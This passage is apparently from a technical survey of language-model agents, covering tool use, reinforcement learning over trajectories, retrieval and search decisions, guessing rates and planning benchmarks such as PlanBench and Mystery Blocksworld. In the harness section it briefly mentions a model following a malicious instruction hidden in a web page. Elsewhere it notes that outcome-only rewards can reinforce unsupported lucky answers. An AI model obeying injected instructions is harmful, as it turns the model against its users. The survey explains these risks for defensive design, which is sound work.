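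Nakano and colleagues then trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They used its scores for reinforcement learning, which produced answers that people preferred to the imitation model's 58% of the time. The simpler method of generating 64 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one did better, at 68%. One likely reason is that the system could visit many more websites over 64 attempts and choose among the results in hindsight.

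*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted a language model to work in a loop of thoughts, actions and observations, without changing its weights. The prompt contained a few worked examples in which a person alternated written thoughts with actions and observations. The paper treats a thought as a kind of action that adds text to the context but produces no observation. On multi-step questions with a Wikipedia search tool, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for actions without thoughts and 29.4% for a chain of thought without actions. It beat both on a fact-checking test. In a sample of wrong answers to the multi-step questions, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with a chain of thought alone and none with ReAct, which failed in other ways, such as repeating the same step or getting nothing useful from a search.

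ReAct's largest gains came in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, where it beat systems trained for the game by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces that success to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the test tasks, not to alternating thoughts with actions. Performance was sensitive to small changes in the examples, such as swapping in synonyms. These findings are a serious objection to treating the written thoughts as evidence of planning. They weaken the case for the loop itself less, because a search can still supply a fact that the model lacks.

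Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model produce its own training data for using tools. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, software ran them, and a filter kept those that made the following words easier to predict. Let $L^+$ be the prediction error when the model sees the call and its result, and $L^-$ the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result. The filter kept a call if

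$$L^- - L^+ \geq \tau$$

where τ is a chosen threshold. In a sentence stating that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, a calculator's answer of 0.29 makes "29%" much easier to predict. After training on the filtered text, a model with 6.7 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at completing factual statements, mostly by calling a question-answering tool. Schick and colleagues allowed only one call per input, to prevent endless calling, so the model could not use one result to choose the next call. It learned to use tools without becoming an agent.

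### Rewarding whole trajectories

Imitation requires examples of the whole process, which are difficult or impossible to collect for long tasks. Yao and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning smaller models on 3,000 successful trajectories generated by ReAct. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the outcome. For a bug fix, the reward R might be 1 if a hidden set of tests passes and 0 otherwise.

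The reward arrives at the end, and training has to pass it back to the earlier steps. Sang and colleagues describe a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt is compared with the rest of its group. In the standard version, attempt i receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and training applies that score to everything the model wrote during the attempt. If two of eight attempts fix the hotel bug, the successful ones score about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training makes each action in the successful attempts more likely, including the mistaken edit at step 2. This crude method works because of repetition. Over many attempts, reading the night-counting function will turn up mostly in successes, while the mistaken edit will turn up in failures too. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the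 model learns nothing from them.

*FOCUS* (2026) is one recent approach to longer tasks. Its training gives credit only for text that the model wrote, excluding tool results and fixed harness text, so that the model isn't rewarded for a test report it did not produce. Summaries the model writes during compaction also receive credit, so it can learn which details its later steps will need. *FOCUS* also samples extra continuations from chosen points partway through a task and compares their outcomes to better estimate whether the earlier steps left the agent in a good position.

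Sang and colleagues report that by 2025, OpenAI's o3 had learned when and how to call tools while reasoning, and Moonshot had trained its K2 model on many synthetic tool-use trajectories, followed by several stages of reinforcement learning. They argue that older algorithms such as PPO could not train agents efficiently over long tasks because they rely on feedback at every step. This overstates the difference between PPO and newer algorithms such as GRPO, since WebGPT used PPO in 2021 with a quality score that arrived only at the end of each episode. GRPO's clearer advantage is that it doesn't need the large additional network that PPO uses to estimate future reward.

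Sang and colleagues also warn that rewarding only the outcome can reinforce a lucky answer that the agent's sources do not support. Research reports are even harder to reward, because no automatic test can check whether an analysis is insightful. This kind of training makes tool use more reliable, though researchers still dispute whether it creates new abilities.

### Skill in the model or in the harness

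Developers can improve an agent by training the model or by building a better harness. A model keeps its trained skills when it is moved to a different harness. *Harness-Zero* (2026) points out that the gains from a harness are lost when the model runs without it, and that the best harness design varies with the task and the model.

Anthropic's experience suggests that elaborate harnesses also become outdated quickly. Sonnet 4.5 needed fresh starts, but these were useless when the same harness ran Opus 4.5, which did not rush to finish. With Opus 4.6, the engineer who built the three-role harness could stop dividing the work into short stages. The evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably alone, but it still caught problems in harder ones. The planner remained useful throughout, because without it the generator built a less ambitious program. Removing most of the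 harness at once had earlier made the results worse without showing which parts mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one part at a time.

Evaluators can use the same procedure to learn which parts of an agent account for its ability. Because a score depends on both the model and the harness, Rombaut declined to rank the 13 coding agents by their published results, which came from different models. Removing one component at a time while keeping the model fixed shows what each component contributes to that model on those tasks.

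For routine planning, tool use and note-taking, the evidence favours training the skill into the model and keeping the harness simple. Permissions and independent checks still belong in the harness, because they must work even when the model makes a mistake or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. For example, Anthropic's managed agents keep passwords and access tokens where code the model writes cannot reach them, however capable the model becomes.

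## Getting information out of weights, documents and searches

A system built on a language model can recall a fact from the model's weights, read it in text already in the context window, or search for it, in several rounds if necessary. Suppose a user asks who the maternal grandfather of Antiochus X Eusebes, an ancient king of Syria, was. The model might recall that he was Ptolemy VIII of Egypt. If it can't, the user could paste in a family tree, or an agent could look up the king's mother and then her father.

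A model's weights contain no information about events after training ended, and the model often fails to produce facts that they do contain. Supplied text can be wrong or irrelevant. Searching takes time and costs money, and a badly worded query may find nothing. The answer alone rarely shows whether it came from the weights, the supplied text or a search. An evaluator can find out by turning search off or changing a name in the supplied text, then checking whether the answer changes.

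### Facts in the weights

Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested whether a language model could serve as a store of facts. They turned known facts into sentences with a word missing, such as a person's birthplace, and counted how often the model filled it in correctly. BERT, an early model with no special training for the task, was competitive with some conventional methods of extracting facts from text.

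A model may be able to recall a fact from its weights in only one direction, whereas a database that lists a film star's mother can be searched by either name. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models could reverse a statement given in the prompt, which suggests that the weakness was in recall, not logic. A reasoning model can in principle get around the problem by listing likely celebrities and recalling each one's parents, which is the easier direction.

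### Thinking before recalling

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested whether a chain of thought helps models answer simple factual questions, which require no multi-step reasoning. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B), so the weights were the same in both conditions. Without a search tool, each model answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow fixed templates. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question.

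Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets. The gap often widened as k grew, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the score at some values of k. Reasoning let models find facts that they did not find in 100 tries without it, whereas on the school-mathematics problems described earlier, the base model found every answer if it had enough tries.

Let $A_k$ be pass@k with reasoning on and $B_k$ the same score with it off. To sum up the effect in one number, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative gain over all values of k up to 100. They weighted each gain by k, so that larger values counted for more, and divided by the sum of the weights, 5,050:

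$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050} \sum_{k=1}^{100} k \left( \frac{A_k}{B_k} - 1 \right)$$

Less capable models gained more by this measure. Gains were not clearly larger on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, but the set had too few complex questions to rule out a difference. About 90% of SimpleQA-Verified questions take a single step, so breaking questions into parts cannot explain most of the improvement.

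The researchers then looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its accuracy on a single try was as follows:

| Condition | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Meaningless filler in place of the reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only chains of thought that state facts, all of them correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The filler was the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original chain of thought. It contains no information, but each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the gain did not come merely from switching the model into reasoning mode. For example, when asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington was inducted into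 the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered correctly with the long filler but incorrectly with the short one or with reasoning off. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

On a single try, filler provided most of the benefit of reasoning, but no amount of it fully matched real reasoning across many tries, so the content must matter too. The chains of thought mostly listed candidate answers, related facts, or plans for a search that the model could not run, and rarely contained deductions. To test whether the related facts helped, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model. Even with reasoning off, the facts helped more than filler of similar length, an effect they call factual priming. For example, with reasoning off, the model misidentified the tenth king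 of Nepal, but it answered correctly when given the list of earlier kings it had recalled itself.

The model may invent some of these facts. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each one separately, this time with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of the chains whose facts were all correct and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference, so the researchers also compared chains of thought for the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, while a slope of 1 would mean no effect. This is weaker evidence of harm than it appears, because some groups contained as few as ten chains, and random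 error in the success rates can pull such a slope below 1 even when there is no effect.

The bottom row of the table shows the gain from keeping only the chains whose facts were correct. This gain is hard to use directly because checking the facts requires web search, and a system with web search could usually look up the answer instead. The result is more useful for training, where developers could reward a model for recalling correct facts before it answers.

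### Training a model to recall

Reinforcement learning can also improve recall when the reward depends only on the final answer. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, this way on trivia questions from TriviaQA, without giving it any documents. Its accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful chains of thought raised accuracy only to 63.8%.

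The improvement carried over only partly to other sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions that people had typed into Google and from 25.5% to 27.6% on multi-step questions. The rise from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA could be chance. When answers had to match exactly, the TriviaQA score rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that gain came from learning to reply with just the answer.

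The training could hardly have added many new facts, because it rewarded only answers the model had already produced. It probably made stored facts easier to reach, and may also have adapted the model to the style of trivia questions. The chains of thought did not look consistently better afterward. In many cases where only the trained model succeeded, it just stated the right answer sooner. A model can therefore get better at recall without getting better at reasoning, and a memorized solution can look like reasoning.

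### Retrieving once

The low SimpleQA scores show how many facts a model of this size cannot recall even after training. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, supplies the missing facts as text. Lewis and colleagues introduced the method under that name in 2020, using Wikipedia as the source. Software divides the documents into passages and represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, called a vector. It then computes a vector for the user's question, finds the passages with the most similar vectors, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Developers can correct or update the documents without retraining the model.

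One search is enough if a single passage contains the answer, but the question about Antiochus X may need two. A fixed pipeline searches once, using the words of the question. It will probably find a passage about Antiochus X, which may name his mother, Cleopatra IV. If the passage that names her father doesn't mention Antiochus, the search will probably miss it, and the model must recall the father from its weights or guess.

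### Using one result to write the next query

*APEX-Searcher* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that writes a plan before it searches. In one example, the agent has to identify a king's maternal grandfather, so it first searches for the king's mother. The second line of its plan is "Who is the father of #1?", and the harness replaces "#1" with the first answer to produce the query "Who is the father of Cleopatra IV?" An untrained model wrote a worse plan for the same question. It never put the mother's name into its second query, and it added a pointless third step to find how the grandfather was related to the king.

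Chen and colleagues tested several methods on four sets of multi-step questions, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. On average, the model answered 14.6% correctly without retrieval, 20.0% with a single retrieval and 37.6% with *APEX-Searcher*. On one of the four sets, it did slightly worse with a single retrieval than with none.

Repeated searching does not always improve results. Two earlier methods that prompt the model to keep searching, without training it to do so, scored 14.5% and 17.9%, both below a single retrieval, though both scored above it with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. Planning without training also had mixed results. It raised the larger model's average from 27.6% to 30.4% but lowered the smaller one's from 13.4% to 12.6%.

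Unlike the single-retrieval system, *APEX-Searcher* had also been trained on questions from three of the four collections, so its lead of almost 18 points reflects training as well as repeated searching. In separate tests on the smaller model, accuracy generally rose as Chen and colleagues allowed more rounds, up to five. Accuracy also rose with the number of documents retrieved, up to about three, then levelled off or fell, probably because the extra text was mostly irrelevant.

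An agent may also have to choose where to search. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Recheck?*, built ten simulated smartphones, each with more than a year of messages, appointments and files. Agents could search the phone's current contents or a store of older records that might since have changed or disappeared from the phone. One version of the strongest agent completed 56.3% of 513 tasks with both sources, 29.2% without the stored records and 18.1% without the phone search. Most of the storage systems kept over 90% of the older records that the tasks needed, but even with the best systems the agents retrieved only about half of them. When the researchers put the missing records directly into the prompt, most of the difficulty disappeared for the strong agents, so their main problem was finding the information.

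### When a search is worth its cost

A search is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a right answer by enough to cover its cost. Let p be the chance of being right without searching and q the chance with it. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and a search costs s. Answering directly is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, and searching first is worth q − (1 − q)c − s. Subtracting the first from the second shows that the system should search when

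$$(q - p)(1 + c) > s$$

Take q = 0.95, c = 1 and s = 0.1. If p = 0.70, the left side is 0.25 × 2 = 0.50, which is above 0.1, so the system should search. Searching raises the expected value from 0.40 to 0.80. If p = 0.98, the left side is −0.06, and searching lowers the expected value from 0.96 to 0.80. Searching would then be a mistake even if s were 0, because in this example the retrieved text is more likely to mislead the model than its own memory is. The break-even point is p = 0.90.

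Under the rule, a system that doesn't search always answers. It could also decline, which is worth 0. With c = 1, declining is better than guessing when p is below 0.50, but a search worth 0.80 is better than either. The harder problem is that the system has to estimate p. A model that is right 70% of the time but estimates 95% will answer when it should search.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, examined how five commercial products make this decision. They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model. Half were on common knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the arms trade. The other half were about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen in price by a certain amount in New Delhi. As far as the researchers could tell, these articles appeared after the models' training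 data ended. Every question had a "not enough information" option.

The models' accuracy without search was close to the two values of p in the example. On common knowledge, all five models were right at least 98.5% of the time. On the news questions, they often declined to answer, but when they did answer, they were right 69% to 79% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so the wording of some questions must have helped the models guess. When GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched, they got about 85% of the news questions right.

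More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", compared with only one of the 200 common-knowledge questions. The products searched at these rates:

| Product | Common knowledge | News, with a time cue | News, without a time cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 34% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 62% | 66% |

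The table omits the fifth product, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because a fault in the test software recorded a search every time. The researchers also did not verify how the software detected Claude's searches. By mistake, GPT-5 mini never received the instruction that told the other products to search only for current or obscure facts. The differences between products are therefore unreliable.

The effect of time cues within a product is more reliable, but Pathirage and Srijomkwan noticed it only after collecting the data, and questions with a cue may differ from the others in other ways. It would be better to test each question twice, with and without the cue. But GPT-5 mini and Grok searched for most of the news questions without a cue and almost none of the common-knowledge questions, so time cues were not the only thing that affected whether they searched.

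Mistral Small's results show why evaluators should record declined answers separately from wrong ones. It did not run a search on 152 of the news questions, and it chose "not enough information" on 90 of those. When it searched, it was right 38 times out of 39. It may have detected that it lacked the facts but not used the search tool that could have supplied them, or it may just decline often.

### Guessing when a fact is unknown

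A model that rarely admits ignorance is likely to skip searches it needs. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess, using 3,000 factual questions with no answer options. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A rate of 59% means that, of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 59% and mostly declined the rest. The denominator leaves out the questions it answered correctly, so the rate is not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

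OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. Google's models guessed much less. In October, Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reported a rise from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium effort, so comparisons should state the effort setting. They should also use the same questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September but has since removed questions that had become too easy, which may partly explain the rise to 59%.

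The most knowledgeable model can still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Fable 5.2 must therefore answer about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. Under this scoring, where the penalty c for a wrong answer is 1, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing, because with no penalty for wrong answers, any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

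A low guessing rate does not require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test at 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The guessing rate is informative only alongside accuracy. If a product can search, an evaluator also needs to know whether the product looks up the facts it would otherwise have guessed.

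## Checking whether a model can plan

The search agent that traced a king's grandfather wrote down its steps before taking any of them. Planning also requires that the steps work, in the order written, from the agent's actual situation.

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can perform it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, performing it leads to the state

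$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

where del(a) contains the facts the action makes false and add(a) those it makes true. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and every goal fact is true at the end. It is optimal if no valid plan costs less. Researchers usually write such problems in a formal language, PDDL, so that a program can check any proposed plan step by step.

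A plan can be plausible without being valid. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "wedding plan", which is easy to mistake for a complete plan if nobody intends to carry it out as written. The one-shot Lisbon itinerary has the same weakness. An agent also has to repair its plan when something unexpected happens, by planning again from a state the original plan did not cover.

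### Three blocks by hand

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in which a single hand moves blocks one at a time. It has four actions. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table and clear; hand empty | Holding x | x on the table; x clear; hand empty |
| Put down x | Holding x | x on the table; x clear; hand empty | Holding x |
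| Stack x on y | Holding x; y clear | x on y; x clear; hand empty | Holding x; y clear |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y and clear; hand empty | Holding x; y clear | x on y; x clear; hand empty |

Suppose block C sits on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A model might answer, "Move C to the table to free A, put A on B, then put B on C." This sounds plausible because it removes the obstruction and covers both parts of the goal. Written out as individual actions, the plan is to unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, and stack B on C. The fifth action, picking up B, fails because A is now on top of it.

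The valid plan contains the same six actions in a different order: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. A reader who checks only that the right actions appear would accept both plans.

Now suppose that, just after the hand picks up B, someone takes B and sets it on A. The next action in the plan, stacking B on C, is impossible because the hand is empty. A repaired plan would unstack B from A, stack B on C, pick up A and stack A on B. An agent that continued with the old plan would fail, and so would one that restarted it, since C is no longer on A.

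### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned problems like this into a test for language models. Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The prompt explains the rules in English and usually includes a solved example. Software translates the model's answer back into formal actions and checks them. Other parts cover finding an optimal plan, verifying a given plan, predicting what a sequence of actions will do, and replanning after a surprise like the one above.

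GPT-4 produced valid plans for 34.3% of the problems and judged given plans correctly 58.6% of the time. It succeeded at replanning 48.1% of the time, more often than at planning from scratch, possibly because part of the work was already done when the situation changed. The prompt also told the model exactly what had changed, whereas an agent may have to notice the change itself.

A model might get these problems right because it has read a lot about stacking things. *PlanBench* therefore includes disguised versions that keep every rule but replace the names with misleading words or random strings. In one version, Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and one object "craves" another instead of sitting on it. A conventional planning program ignores what names mean, so the disguise doesn't affect it. A model that works from the stated rules should still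 be able to solve the problem, even without the help of associations with blocks.

Without a solved example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 plain problems, one with misleading names and none with random strings, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). Telling GPT-4 how to translate the names back into ordinary block terms raised its Mystery score only to 10%. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model fine-tuned on planning problems produced no valid plans when the names were changed. It tended to ignore the new vocabulary and answer with the original Blocksworld actions.

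*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview within a week of its release in September 2024. The model solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings for names. The best ordinary model had solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and none had reached 5% on those with misleading names. But o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it correctly labelled 27 as impossible and gave a full plan for 54.

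A lower score on disguised problems is hard to interpret, because strange names also make a problem harder to read and copy accurately. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed a growing share of the facts in Blocksworld problems. Valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40% with all of them changed. The additional failures were actions whose preconditions did not hold and actions written in the wrong form. A wrongly written action may be only a slip with an unfamiliar name, so the drop does not measure planning alone. Success on disguised problems is better evidence than failure, because familiarity is less likely to explain it.

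### Matching the planning programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, provide the best evidence of such success. They generated 360 new problems, 45 from each of eight domains in the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains included Blocksworld, an elevator, a delivery network and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem, without tools, and a validator checked every plan. The planning programs had 30 minutes per problem. The disguised version replaced all the names with random strings.

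| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA, a widely used planner | 204 | 204 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when they were disguised with random names. Its chains of thought show that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from the structure of the problem. It never identified the other four. The net loss was seven problems in each group, though it should have been far larger in the unidentified domains if recognition explained the model's success. The limit on output length may account for some of the loss, because disguised problems required much longer chains of thought, some of which reached that limit.

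Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain where solutions are repetitive, but only 16 of 45 in a domain about coordinating planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. The planners also ran on a single processor core, using far less computing power than the models.

A valid plan doesn't show that the model searched for it. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This recipe solves any Blocksworld problem, though usually with unnecessary moves. Following it through hundreds of blocks requires tracking the state accurately but making few choices. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and conventional planners still have a clear advantage there, according to Corrêa and colleagues. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) therefore examines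 whether models' plans are optimal as well as valid. Researchers examine a network's activity to investigate a separate question, whether it looks ahead internally.

### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. They cited results in which only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, and even fewer worked when the names in the planning problems were changed. They also argued that a model spends the same time on each token however hard the problem is, so it cannot be reasoning systematically. On a puzzle that involves colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour, GPT-4 did worse when asked to criticise its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct ones it had already found.

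In LLM-Modulo, a model proposes plans and outside critics check them. One critic might test whether each action is possible and another whether the plan meets a deadline. If any critic finds a fault, the model receives the criticism and proposes another plan. A plan that passes is valid as long as the critics are sound and cover everything that matters. The system can still fail if the model never proposes a good plan. An LLM-Modulo system using ordinary models solved 82% of a subset of the *PlanBench* Blocksworld problems.

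The claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds. A reasoning model can spend more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens before it answers, so it isn't restricted to the computation available for a single token. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that a chain of thought changes the original prompt. It does, but the model combined with its chain of thought can still plan.

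The advice to check plans externally still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and Corrêa and colleagues needed a validator to identify them. External checking can also improve a reasoning model's results. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam et al., 2025) reports that embedding o1 in a larger system improved its results.

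A sound critic is hard to get in practice. Blocksworld has complete formal rules, but nobody has written such rules for planning a trip to Lisbon. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that models could draft the rules for people to correct. A critic based on incomplete rules would accept some plans that fail, just as some faulty programs pass an incomplete set of software tests.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

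In June 2025, Apple researchers reported that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became complex enough (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking*). They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks require at least 255. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

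A simulator checked each move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution algorithm made little difference, even though they then only had to carry it out.

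Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that the models were reaching their token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows 12 disks but not 13. The objection holds for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks, but it does not explain failures with eight disks. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, but suggested that the models cut their own answers short. That could explain an incomplete list of moves but not an illegal move near its beginning, and with eight disks the first error typically came at around move 40.

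Two later experiments are also evidence against the idea that output limits cause the failures. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the puzzle and found that they never ran out.

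The objection about impossible puzzles is entirely correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original experiment marked models as failing these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They note that models mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves, so some of the original finding still holds.

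Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat that held three. In a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so solving the large puzzle only requires repeating the same steps. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that their models did badly on small River Crossing puzzles because examples are rare online, which would mean that training coverage matters more than the number of moves.

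Lawsen also objected to making models write out every move. Several models almost always succeeded when asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, though Lawsen ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the algorithm is well known and probably in the training data, so writing it shows little about reasoning. The program is indeed weak evidence of planning, but the algorithm's familiarity also weakens their own test, because a model that already knows it doesn't need to find a plan and only has to execute the steps accurately. Small errors accumulate over hundreds of moves, so accuracy could collapse even if the model understands the puzzle.

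The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures without tools, even when they were given the procedure. The experiment does not establish a permanent limit on reasoning or show how well an agent would do if it could run code. Later models have also produced much longer valid plans. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for the elevator problem.

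### Running a planning test

A planning test can separate these explanations if it changes one condition at a time.

1. Write the rules in PDDL or build a simulator, generate new problems, and confirm with a conventional planner that they have solutions. Include a few that the planner has proved impossible and score them separately. Have software check every action and record the first one that fails, along with any answer that stops early.

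2. Run the same problems with normal names, misleading names and random strings. Check the chain of thought, if it is available, for signs that the model has recognised the problem. Count badly written actions separately from impossible ones.

3. Increase the length of the shortest plan gradually, and include some long problems with repetitive solutions and some short ones with few valid solutions. Debnath and colleagues found a cheap way to rank problems by length without solving them. It uses an old planning formula that assumes actions never make a fact false, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true ones.

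4. Test with and without tools. Without them, the score reflects what the model can work out and track by itself. With them, it shows what the agent can accomplish, perhaps by writing a search program or calling a planner. If only the score without tools collapses as plans get longer, the problem is probably in execution.

5. Change the state partway through, first telling the agent and then, in another run, leaving it to find out. Some changes should make the rest of the plan impossible, and others should be harmless. An agent that repairs the plan only when told has trouble noticing changes, while one that replans after every harmless change is not checking whether its old plan still works.

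## Measuring how long a chain of actions an agent can sustain

An agent with a valid plan can still fail by getting one step wrong, and a longer plan gives it more chances to fail. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. Then the agent completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it does so 90% of the time.

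Solving for n gives the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

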